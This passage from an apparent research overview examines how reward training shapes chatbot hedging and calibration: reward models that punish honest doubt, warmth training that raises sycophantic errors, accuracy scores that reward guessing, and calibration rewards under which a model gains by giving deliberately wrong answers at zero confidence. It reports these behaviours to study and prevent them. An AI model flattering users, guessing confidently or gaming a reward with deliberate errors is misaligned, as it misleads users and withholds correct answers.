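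This isn't necessarily a problem, because the chatbot also earns more by hedging when it is wrong. What matters is which effect is larger. If $p$ is its chance of being right, hedging pays on average only if

$$(1-p) \times (\text{gain from hedging a wrong answer}) > p \times (\text{cost of hedging a right one})$$

If hedging a wrong answer gains as much reward as hedging a right answer loses, hedging increases the expected reward only when the chatbot is more likely to be wrong than right. The chatbot with a 60% chance of being right would then learn to drop its honest hedge, even though the reward model ranks all four answers in the ideal order. For hedging to increase the expected reward, the gain would have to be more than one and a half times the loss at 60%, and more than nine times the loss at 90%.

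So a reward model can follow the proposed order perfectly and still train a chatbot to be overconfident. The order is a reasonable minimum, and all five reward models fell well short of it, but it doesn't specify how much doubt a chatbot should express.

The order is also hard to apply when the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It then gives the right and wrong versions of a plain answer the same score, and can satisfy the order only by giving the hedged versions that score too. A reader who might act on the answer would surely prefer the hedge in that case. Fein and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their ideal to tasks within the reward model's ability, but honest doubt is most useful on questions at the edge of a system's knowledge.

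### Hedging in a disagreement

People seem to welcome hedges more when someone is telling them they are wrong. Psychologists use the term conversational receptiveness for language that shows willingness to engage with an opposing view. In 2020, Yeomans and colleagues identified hedging as one of its features, along with acknowledging the other person's perspective, stressing points of agreement and putting things positively. People who communicate this way tend to be more persuasive, and those who disagree with them are more willing to work with them.

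Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, built an automatic measure of receptiveness from ten features of a text. They weighted the features by fitting the measure to people's ratings of 2,860 texts. Hedging had a weight of 0.107, close to the weight for acknowledging the other person's view (0.130). Hostility had the largest effect, with a weight of −0.351.

The researchers then asked 200 people to compare replies to posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Each pair had an original reply and a more receptive rewrite, both telling the poster that they were in the wrong. On a seven-point scale, people rated the rewrites of human replies 1.50 points higher than the originals. They rated the rewrites of a language model's replies only 0.13 points higher, probably because the originals were already fairly receptive.

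People who agreed that the writer was in the wrong liked the receptive versions too. Among them, the gain for human replies was 1.66 points, so the preference wasn't just sympathy for the person being criticized.

This was a side-by-side comparison, like those used to collect preference data, and the gentler answer won. Hedging may therefore lower the reward when someone asks for a capital city and raise it when they ask whether they were unfair to their sister. A reward model could learn both rules because its input includes the prompt as well as the answer.

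That is an inference. The rewrites changed several features at once, and their hedges may have contributed little to people's preference. Isley and colleagues also didn't test any reward models. A direct test would be to add only "I think" or "perhaps" to a criticism and see whether its score goes up.

If the reward does change sign, it could teach the chatbot to sound sure about dates and drug doses, where a warning could prevent harm, and tentative about opinions it would give every time it was asked. Some of that tentativeness would just be politeness, but a user who reads "you may have been a little unfair" as real doubt would misjudge how firm the verdict was.

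Isley and colleagues also found that a gentler manner can change what a model concludes. They compared a model's verdict on a user's own telling of a story with its verdict on a neutral third-person version. A score of 0.5 means the version made no difference, and a higher score means the model went easier on the user. Telling the models to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54.

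The shift almost disappeared when each model wrote its reply first and then revised the wording while keeping its original judgment. Claude then scored 0.48 and Gemini 0.50, although both sounded much more receptive than before. So a model can be tactful without losing its independence, even though simply asking it for tact can make it less independent.

### Warmth and real errors

Training for warmth can also make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to give warmer responses. The warmer models' error rates on consequential tasks were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the original models.

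Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) describe the method in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took 1,617 real conversations, rewrote the chatbot's replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content, and trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies. This procedure did not deliberately reward wrong answers.

The models nevertheless made more mistakes on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. Errors on ordinary questions rose by an average of 7.43 points across all tasks, less than the headline range suggests. The increase was 11 points when users stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." It was also larger when users said they were sad.

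Four of the five models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply become less capable. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two models on the same conversations in a cold, terse style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warmth therefore seems to have caused most of the increase in errors.

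These errors are not pratfalls, because a warm answer that confirms a user's false belief doesn't look like a mistake, so the user can't enjoy it as one. They also don't fit the definition of a performed mistake very well, since training rewarded the warm manner and the errors were a side effect.

The experiment used imitation rather than preference training, so it doesn't show that people's choices cause the same problem. But people in Isley's experiment chose the more receptive replies, and ChatGPT's users seemed to like the sycophantic update. If raters reward warmth in general, preference training could make a chatbot less accurate even if no one prefers a mistake. There is better evidence for this route to a likeable but unreliable chatbot than for the pratfall effect.

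### Imperfection as a goal

Training can produce human-like flaws when developers want them. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a language model that imitates customers, so that companies can test their customer-service chatbots without real customers. A good imitation needs some of the typos, fillers and unfinished sentences that real customers produce.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate real customers. They then rewarded it for matching how a real customer's interest in the product rose and fell during a conversation, and for ending at the same level of interest. Annotators read pairs of conversations and tried to pick the one with the real customer. They were right 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. When general-purpose models played the customer, they were right more than 98% of the time.

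The annotators also said that a lack of human imperfections gave the simulated customers away in 93.8% to 98.8% of the conversations with three off-the-shelf models, even though one was designed for role-play. For the researchers' own model, the figure was 12.2% after imitation training and 3.0% after training with the rewards.

Imitation therefore seems to account for most of the difference. The figure fell further in the second stage, although the reward had no term for typos or fillers. The reason is unclear, but the replies also became shorter. The result fits the earlier calculation, in which rewards can only multiply habits that a model already has. A model can easily acquire the habit by copying human text, and later rewards for something else won't necessarily remove it.

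Chen and colleagues wanted their model to pass for a customer, so they had it make mistakes on purpose. An assistant has a different job, and its developers normally train it on polished answers. The experiment shows that it is easy to make a model produce such flaws, but not that they would appear without anyone trying.

None of these studies found a chatbot that had learned through ordinary preference training to fake mistakes, but none of them tested for this, so they are only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Researchers have studied hedging much more, and for factual answers they have measured a bias against it.

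The closest thing to a performed mistake in this research is agreeing with a user's error. Fein and colleagues gave their five reward models questions that each could answer correctly, but had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. A chatbot trained on those scores could learn to make errors it could avoid, which would count as performed mistakes. But these errors would please users by agreeing with them, whereas a pratfall depends on the user noticing the mistake.

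## Training that rewards calibration directly

For questions with known answers, a developer doesn't need a reward model. A program compares the chatbot's answer with an answer key and gives it 1 point if they match and 0 if they don't. A chatbot can't raise this score by sounding charming or sure of itself. But the program also gives 0 points for "I don't know", so a chatbot that is unsure can only gain by guessing.

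### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

In November 2025, researchers asked three leading chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it didn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that such answers persist because developers grade models without penalizing wrong guesses. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

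The same incentive affects which models and training methods developers choose, because developers compare them on public tests. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even that test could score "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

They also compared two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

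| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told both models that guessing carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini stopped holding back answers and scored slightly higher, with 21.8% right against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's lower score in the first test was therefore due to caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

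### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model with a chance $p$ of being right gains by answering if

$$p - (1-p) \times \frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which is true exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that has an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points.

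Exams have long used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is large.

They tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a simple technique for reducing errors. Each model answered a question twice, and the technique replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the two disagreed. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, this lowered all four models' scores, and Grok 4 fell from 0.49 to 0.36. When the question stated a 1-point penalty for errors, the technique raised all four scores, and GPT-5 rose from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that made the models more reliable.

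Without the technique, all four models were overconfident enough to score below zero under the larger penalties of 3 and 9 points per error, so each would have scored higher by refusing every question.

This scoring has two gaps that matter for hedging. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. The scoring also has categories only for right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and none for a hedged answer such as "I think it's Nouakchott". It can teach a model when to decline to answer, but not how much doubt to express when it does answer.

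### Scoring the stated confidence

A developer can fill the second gap by having the model state its confidence and scoring that too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and receives the reward

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared part is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best score on average by stating its true chance of being right.

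The table shows how this works for a model with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

RLCR penalizes a chatbot equally for stating a confidence 30 points too low or 30 points too high. This is an advance on a reward model, which can't distinguish hedges that reflect real uncertainty from hedges that only make the chatbot more likable. Under RLCR, a chatbot that always gets the capital of Mauritania right earns a reward of 0.84 if it claims to be 60% sure and 1 if it says it is certain. Over many questions, training would therefore remove the hedges that only add charm and keep those that reflect real uncertainty.

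Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

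The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into groups with similar confidence.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

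On the kind of question used in training, the model's stated confidence was off by an average of 3 points, and it lost almost no accuracy. Using RLCR to train on mathematics instead reduced calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10, again with nearly the same accuracy as ordinary training.

The results on unfamiliar questions are less reassuring. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 21 points, which is much better than the 46 points after accuracy training but still too large for a user to take "80% sure" at face value. The model also gave contradictory answers to the same question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

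RLCR also has the model write a short analysis of its uncertainty before it states a number, so the analysis might have caused the improvement instead of the reward. Damani and colleagues found that asking the accuracy-trained model for the same analysis lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the accuracy-trained model's. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and asking a chatbot to reflect on its doubts helps little on its own.

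### How a calibration reward can produce deliberate errors

Without the extra point for being right, the RLCR reward would encourage wrong answers.

Suppose a developer uses the Brier score alone. A model with a 60% chance of being right does best by saying so, and its average reward is

$$-(0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2) = -0.24$$

If the model instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states 0% confidence, its reward is 0, which is higher than the expected reward for the honest answer. Adding 1 point for a right answer raises the honest answer's expected reward to 0.36 and leaves the deliberate error's at 0.

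An honest answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $-p(1-p)$ on average under the Brier score alone, which is never above zero. With the extra point for a correct answer, it earns $p^2$ on average, which is never below zero and grows with $p$.

An error of this kind is a performed mistake, although not one caused by people's fondness for blunders. It is less deceptive than the staged slip because the model gives it a confidence of zero, which an attentive reader can take as a warning. The reader still doesn't get the correct answer that the model could have given.

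A developer who checked only calibration would miss the problem because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe from this. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer given with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Greater confidence should never lower the reward for a right answer or raise it for a wrong one, and stating the true probability should give the best average reward. A model should also never earn less, on average, by having a better chance of being right. Tan and colleagues proved that a reward meets all of these demands exactly when

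$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

where $f'$ and $g'$ are the slopes of the two functions, and $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are the rewards as confidence approaches zero. The first part keeps the stated confidence honest. The second part blocks deliberate errors by requiring that, at zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. As confidence rises from there, the reward for a right answer can only go up and the reward for a wrong one can only go down, so the right answer never falls behind.

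The Brier score alone fails the second part, because a right answer at zero confidence scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0. RLCR only just passes, because both score 0. If the weight of its calibration term is doubled, RLCR fails, and a deliberate error scores higher on average than a real attempt whenever the model has less than an even chance of being right. If a developer instead keeps the original weight but replaces the Brier score with the logarithm of the stated probability, another popular proper scoring rule, deliberate errors score higher whenever that chance is below about 65%.

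Tan and colleagues then trained small open models to test whether this would happen. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B) on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing.

| Reward | When deliberate errors pay | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR, calibration term doubled | Below a 50% chance | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
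| Accuracy plus logarithmic score | Below a 65% chance | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | Almost always | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results closely match the theory. With the calibration term doubled, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, where it was more often below the threshold. When trained on the Brier score alone, it almost entirely stopped giving right answers.

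Some of these "errors" were refusals. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which the grader marked as wrong. This reply would be honest if the model had no idea of the answer, but it had been able to answer many of the questions correctly.

The effect was also unpredictable. Doubling the calibration term barely affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on a harder set. A developer who tested this unsafe reward only on the first set would have missed the problem. Training can also go badly with a safe reward, which gives the model no incentive to fail. One reward that met every condition for safety still cut accuracy on the easier problems in the harder set from 53% to 33%.

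Tan and colleagues also designed safe rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. The trained models mostly leaned toward the error with the smaller penalty. Developers can use these rewards to make a model slightly cautious about medicine, for example, without relying on raters to like a cautious tone.

### From penalties to probabilities

The two approaches described so far, penalising guesses and scoring confidence, are closely related. Wu, Liu and colleagues found this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026), while trying to train a model on Kalai's penalties.

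Their first attempt followed the proposal directly, giving each training question a random threshold and the matching penalty for errors. It didn't work. The model, Qwen3-4B, refused about as often whatever the threshold was, and it refused too much even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

In their second attempt, they left the threshold out of the question and had the model state its confidence. The reward was the model's average score across all possible thresholds, with its answer counting only at thresholds its confidence met. If all thresholds are equally likely, and the points are rescaled to stay between −1 and 1, this average is $2aq - q^2$, which equals the RLCR reward, $a - (q-a)^2$. A model that scores well on it has in effect learned to handle every threshold, so a user can choose one afterwards.

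Wu and colleagues trained the model on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The last column of the table shows how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer had higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for accuracy | 36.1% | 0.56 | 79% |
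| Qwen3-4B, behavioural calibration | 39.5% | 0.18 | 90% |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 68.0% | 0.16 | 71% |

The small model solved far fewer problems than GPT-5, but its confidence better predicted which of its answers were right. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and here it was only prompted to state its confidence. Still, the comparison shows that a model can get better at recognising its errors without making far fewer of them.

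The researchers then tested the model on SimpleQA's factual questions, with no training beyond the mathematics. Its calibration error was 0.46, down from 0.82 before training, which they describe as on par with frontier models such as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's error was similar at 0.45, but Grok 4's was 0.31 and GPT-5's was 0.10. The trained model was still far too confident, since it got only 5.8% of the questions right and an error of 0.46 means that it typically claimed about a 50% chance of being right.

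Wu and colleagues also had the model rate its confidence in each step of a solution, so that an interface could highlight the doubtful ones. The answer key covered only the final answer, so they had to combine the ratings into one number to score them. Multiplying the ratings worked badly for individual steps. Ten steps rated at 80% multiply to about 11%, which may be a fair estimate for a wrong solution even though 80% is much too high for most of its steps. Using the lowest rating worked better, because the model could then give the whole solution 11% only by rating its weakest step at 11%, which put the warning in a useful place instead of spreading mild doubt across every step.

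### Matching the words to intrinsic confidence

All of these methods train a number, while users mostly read words, and the two can disagree.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) handled numerical and verbal confidence in separate stages. RLCR compares stated confidence with whether the answer is right, while their main reward compares it with the model's intrinsic confidence, estimated from how well repeated answers agree. They call a match between stated and intrinsic confidence faithful calibration.

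In the first stage, the model attaches a confidence to every sentence it writes. It earns more reward when these numbers are close to its intrinsic confidence, with smaller rewards for accuracy, ordinary calibration and correct formatting. The model also predicts how faithful its own numbers are. If an answer is more faithful than the model's other attempts at the same question, training reinforces it by an extra factor of

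$$1 + Z, \qquad Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

where each $F$ is the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close to the intrinsic one. An accurate prediction can therefore double the push towards a faithful answer. This is the "metacognitive feedback" of the title, metacognition being the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

In the second stage, a separate language model rewrites the answer to include hedges. It receives a list of hedges that fit each sentence's confidence score, along with details such as the audience and preferred style. The model can adapt the wording to the reader, but the score limits how much doubt it may express.

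The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 and one Llama model on 2,000 trivia questions and tested them on ten question sets. They scored faithfulness from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reward | With metacognitive feedback | After rewriting into words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

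Much larger models scored lower, even with prompts designed to help them: 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.61 for GPT-5. The hedges were almost as faithful as the numbers, and human judges overwhelmingly preferred their wording to that of an earlier method that tended to repeat the same phrases.

Liu and colleagues say that metacognitive feedback improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. The 63% was for Qwen3, which did slightly worse with the ordinary reward than with no training. For Llama, the improvement was about 9%. Llama's intrinsic confidence also predicted its accuracy less well after metacognitive feedback than after the ordinary reward, with Brier scores of 0.26 and 0.20 respectively (lower is better).

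Hedging that faithfully reflects a model's confidence doesn't always help the user. If a chatbot keeps giving the same wrong answer, the faithful response is to state it without a hedge, and the user gets no warning. RLCR would penalise that certainty because it checks whether the answer is correct. Comparing hedges with the model's intrinsic confidence, however, addresses performed hedging directly, since it penalises any doubt that the model's repeated answers don't support. Liu and colleagues reward both kinds of calibration but acknowledge a trade-off between them, with the right balance depending on the use.

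### How often current models guess

The models in these experiments are small, and companies rarely publish the rewards they use for their best ones, but outside tests give some idea of the results. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Their firm, Artificial Analysis, uses the questions to measure what it calls the hallucination rate, which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. This is roughly how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

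The firm published the following rates in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Effort is how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Model | Developer | Effort | Guessed when it didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
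| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | – | 4% |

Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess, and the rate can change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra guessed 51% of the time, compared with 92% for its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%, but this may not mean that it guesses more than GPT-6 Astra, because Artificial Analysis changed its set of questions in October.

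A low rate doesn't by itself show that a model is calibrated. A chatbot that answered "I don't know" to everything would score a perfect 0%. A model also lowers its rate when it refuses a question it could have answered. In a September ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

A high guessing rate can also make a knowledgeable model look worse than it is. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy in the current ranking, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its guessing rate is high because those wrong answers make up more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. But a user would get a wrong answer to only about one question in eight, and far more right answers than from a tiny model that refused nearly everything.

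Most importantly, the rate doesn't measure how confident a model sounded. "It's Nouadhibou" and "It might be Nouadhibou, but please check" both count as wrong answers. To measure calibration, the firm would need to record how confident each answer sounded and check how often answers at each level of confidence were right. Google's low rates could mean that its models mostly decline the questions they would get wrong, that they decline questions readily in general, or some of both.

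The incentives that Kalai and colleagues criticise have begun to change, at least in this ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* bases 10% of the firm's main index on accuracy on these questions and another 5% on a low hallucination rate. A developer can therefore raise a model's index score by training it to refuse to answer, but gets no credit for training it to express the right amount of uncertainty in an answer.

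### Where there is no answer key

Every reward for accuracy in these experiments depends on someone knowing the right answer. That works for trivia, mathematics and reading tests, but less well for a summary that is mostly right. Tan and colleagues list partial credit among the problems they have yet to solve. When a user asks whether they were unfair to their sister, there may be no right answer to check against.

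Preferences still shape a chatbot's tone in such conversations, along with any written principles the developer applies. Anthropic's rule against false modesty and bluster resembles the Brier score, which penalises both underconfidence and overconfidence, but the rule also covers opinions and advice, where no program can check the answer.

OpenAI's Model Spec has been less exact about factual errors. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, say the December 2025 version gives only a "vague ranking" in which a correct answer is best, no answer is second and a wrong answer is worst. Any penalty for errors, however small, fits that order. A chatbot could follow it by answering whenever it had a 5% chance of being right, or only when it was 95% sure. The October 2026 version names honesty and transparency as a value, but that doesn't set a confidence threshold for answering either.

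A developer who combines these methods also has to decide how much weight to give each. If a reward model penalizes "I think" while a calibration reward favors it, how often the chatbot uses the phrase will depend on which reward has more weight. A model might also satisfy both by putting an accurate confidence score in a hidden field and writing confident prose for the user.

Liu's approach partly gets around the lack of an answer key, because measuring intrinsic confidence doesn't require one. A developer could ask a chatbot the question about the sister twenty times. If it reached the same verdict every time, "you may have been a little unfair" would express more doubt than its answers support. Nobody in these studies has trained a model this way on personal advice, and a person or another model would have to judge whether two differently worded verdicts agreed.

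## How performed doubt and staged mistakes can be detected

Methods for checking whether a chatbot hedges or makes mistakes for effect differ mainly in how much access they need. Anyone with a transcript can count the hedges. Comparing hedges with errors requires an answer key, and estimating the chatbot's intrinsic confidence requires asking it the same question many times. Usually only the developer can inspect the reward model or the training data. More access generally gives better evidence, but all of these methods can produce false alarms.

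### Counting phrases

Bakhshi, who found twice the human rate of performed hesitancy in AI essays, worked from wording alone. He sorted expressions of doubt into two groups. Genuine markers give the likelihood of a claim or the basis for it, as in "probably", "judging by the biopsy results" or "we measured". Performed markers only sound thoughtful, as in "deeply nuanced" or "it depends on how one defines causation". He then calculated a genuine-to-performed ratio,

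$$\frac{g}{p+1}$$

where $g$ and $p$ are the numbers of genuine and performed markers per sentence. The last column of the table divides $g$ by $p$ directly. It uses each group's average rates, so it is only a rough check.

| Writers | Genuine, per 100 sentences | Performed, per 100 sentences | Bakhshi's ratio | Simple division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.3 | 5.7 | 0.27 | 5.0 |
| Other people | 18.2 | 5.8 | 0.17 | 3.1 |
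| AI models | 24.2 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 2.1 |

The AI essays rank between the two human groups on Bakhshi's ratio, but they rank last if genuine markers are simply divided by performed ones. The rankings differ because he adds 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and this 1 is so much larger than $p$ that doubling $p$ barely changes the result. The added 1 also undermines his rule that a ratio below 1 means performed markers outweigh genuine ones, since the experts score 0.27 even though they use about five genuine markers for every performed one.

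He also found that about 24% of the AI essays ended by leaving their question open, compared with 8% of the non-experts' essays and 3% of the experts'. The AI essays contained fewer mid-argument corrections, such as "or rather", than the experts' essays (0.17 per essay against 0.40), so they show no sign of staged slips. However, people rarely leave slips in a finished essay, so a model imitating essays would be unlikely to add them.

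The main weakness is that the category depends only on the phrase. "It's probably Nouakchott" counts as genuine doubt even from a chatbot that never gets the question wrong, and "this is deeply complex" counts as performed doubt even from a writer who really is confused. An AI model also assigned the labels, and Bakhshi didn't formally check them against human labels. Still, counting phrases is easy enough to do for every new version of a chatbot, and a sudden jump would be worth investigating.

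### Checking hedges against the answers

With an answer key, a tester can check whether a chatbot's hedged answers are wrong more often than its other answers. Suppose two chatbots each answer 1,000 questions, get 800 right and hedge on 200. One is more likely to hedge when its answer is wrong, while the other hedges at random.

| | Informative chatbot | Random chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers that are right | 50 of 200 (25%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
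| Plain answers that are right | 750 of 800 (93.75%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |
| Errors a user catches by checking every hedged answer | 150 | 40 |
| Errors that remain | 50 | 160 |

The two chatbots are equally accurate and hedge equally often, so neither measure would distinguish them. A user who checks all 200 of the random chatbot's hedged answers finds 40 errors, as many as they would expect to find in 200 answers chosen at random.

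With this many questions, if hedges are unrelated to errors, the measured gap in error rate between hedged and plain answers has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A gap of 10 points or more would therefore be good evidence that the hedges carry some information.

A chatbot's hedges can be useless even when its overall figures are good. Suppose 200 of the questions are medical, and the chatbot hedges all of those and no others because its developer wanted it to sound cautious about medicine. If it gets 50 of the medical questions right and 750 of the others, its overall results match those of the informative chatbot. But the hedge doesn't help someone with a medical question judge whether the answer is right, because every medical answer has one. Testers should compare hedged and plain answers within each subject, and preferably at each level of difficulty.

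A poor match between hedges and errors doesn't prove that the hedges are performed. A chatbot whose hedges look random might be sincerely hedging on questions where its answers vary from one attempt to the next, even if those aren't the questions it gets wrong. To distinguish poor self-knowledge from a show of doubt, a tester needs to measure the chatbot's intrinsic confidence.

### Asking the same question many times

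The usual measure comes from repeated sampling. A tester takes one response from the chatbot, asks the same question again $K$ times, and has another model judge whether each new response contradicts a given sentence in the original. The intrinsic confidence in that sentence is

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of responses that contradict it}}{K}$$

If a chatbot answers "Nouakchott" and eight of 20 further responses name another city, its intrinsic confidence is 60%. With only 20 responses, this estimate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Even if none of the 20 responses contradicted the first answer, the chatbot could still name a different city one time in eight.

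Measures of faithful calibration compare this figure with how confident the wording sounds to people. Suppose listeners take "I think it's Nouakchott, but I'm not sure" to mean about 55% confidence. The gap is 5 points for the chatbot that names the city six times in ten, and 45 points for the one that always names it. Some gap is normal even for a plain answer, since people in the earlier rating study put an unhedged statement at 70 to 85, 15 to 30 points below the confidence of a chatbot that always gives the same answer.

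A chatbot's hedges might also have their own consistent meanings. If its "perhaps" always meant 90% confidence, people would misread the word at first but could learn to translate it. Liu and Cohan tested this possibility in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They gave 13 models 11 sets of questions and asked them to hedge when uncertain, with at most one hedge per sentence. For each phrase, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence across the sentences that contained it. They counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase too.

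The table shows five of the models. Each error is the gap between a phrase's average confidence and the model's actual confidence in new sentences, first on the same set of questions and then on a different set. Ranking agreement measures how well the order of the phrases, from least to most confident, held up from one set to another, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Error, same set | Error, different set | Ranking agreement | Ranking agreement, hedges only |
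|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 (1.7B) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

A user who learned what a phrase meant on one kind of question would often misjudge it on another. GPT-5's error, which isn't in the table, rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The ranking is mostly unreliable without the plain answers, though it looks respectable with them. Most of these models used plain statements when they were more confident and hedges when they were less so, but their choice of hedge indicated very little about their confidence. When Liu and Cohan told four models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty, the phrases became slightly harder to tell apart by confidence in all four.

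Liu and Cohan's plots for Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen3 (32B) come closest to showing performed hedging. The phrases these models used when their intrinsic confidence was high tended to be the ones people would misread most. If a model is almost certain, people can greatly misjudge its confidence only if its words sound too doubtful. They suggest that models may use such phrases automatically, whatever their intrinsic confidence. But the instructions encouraged hedging, so the experiment doesn't show how often the models would do this unprompted.

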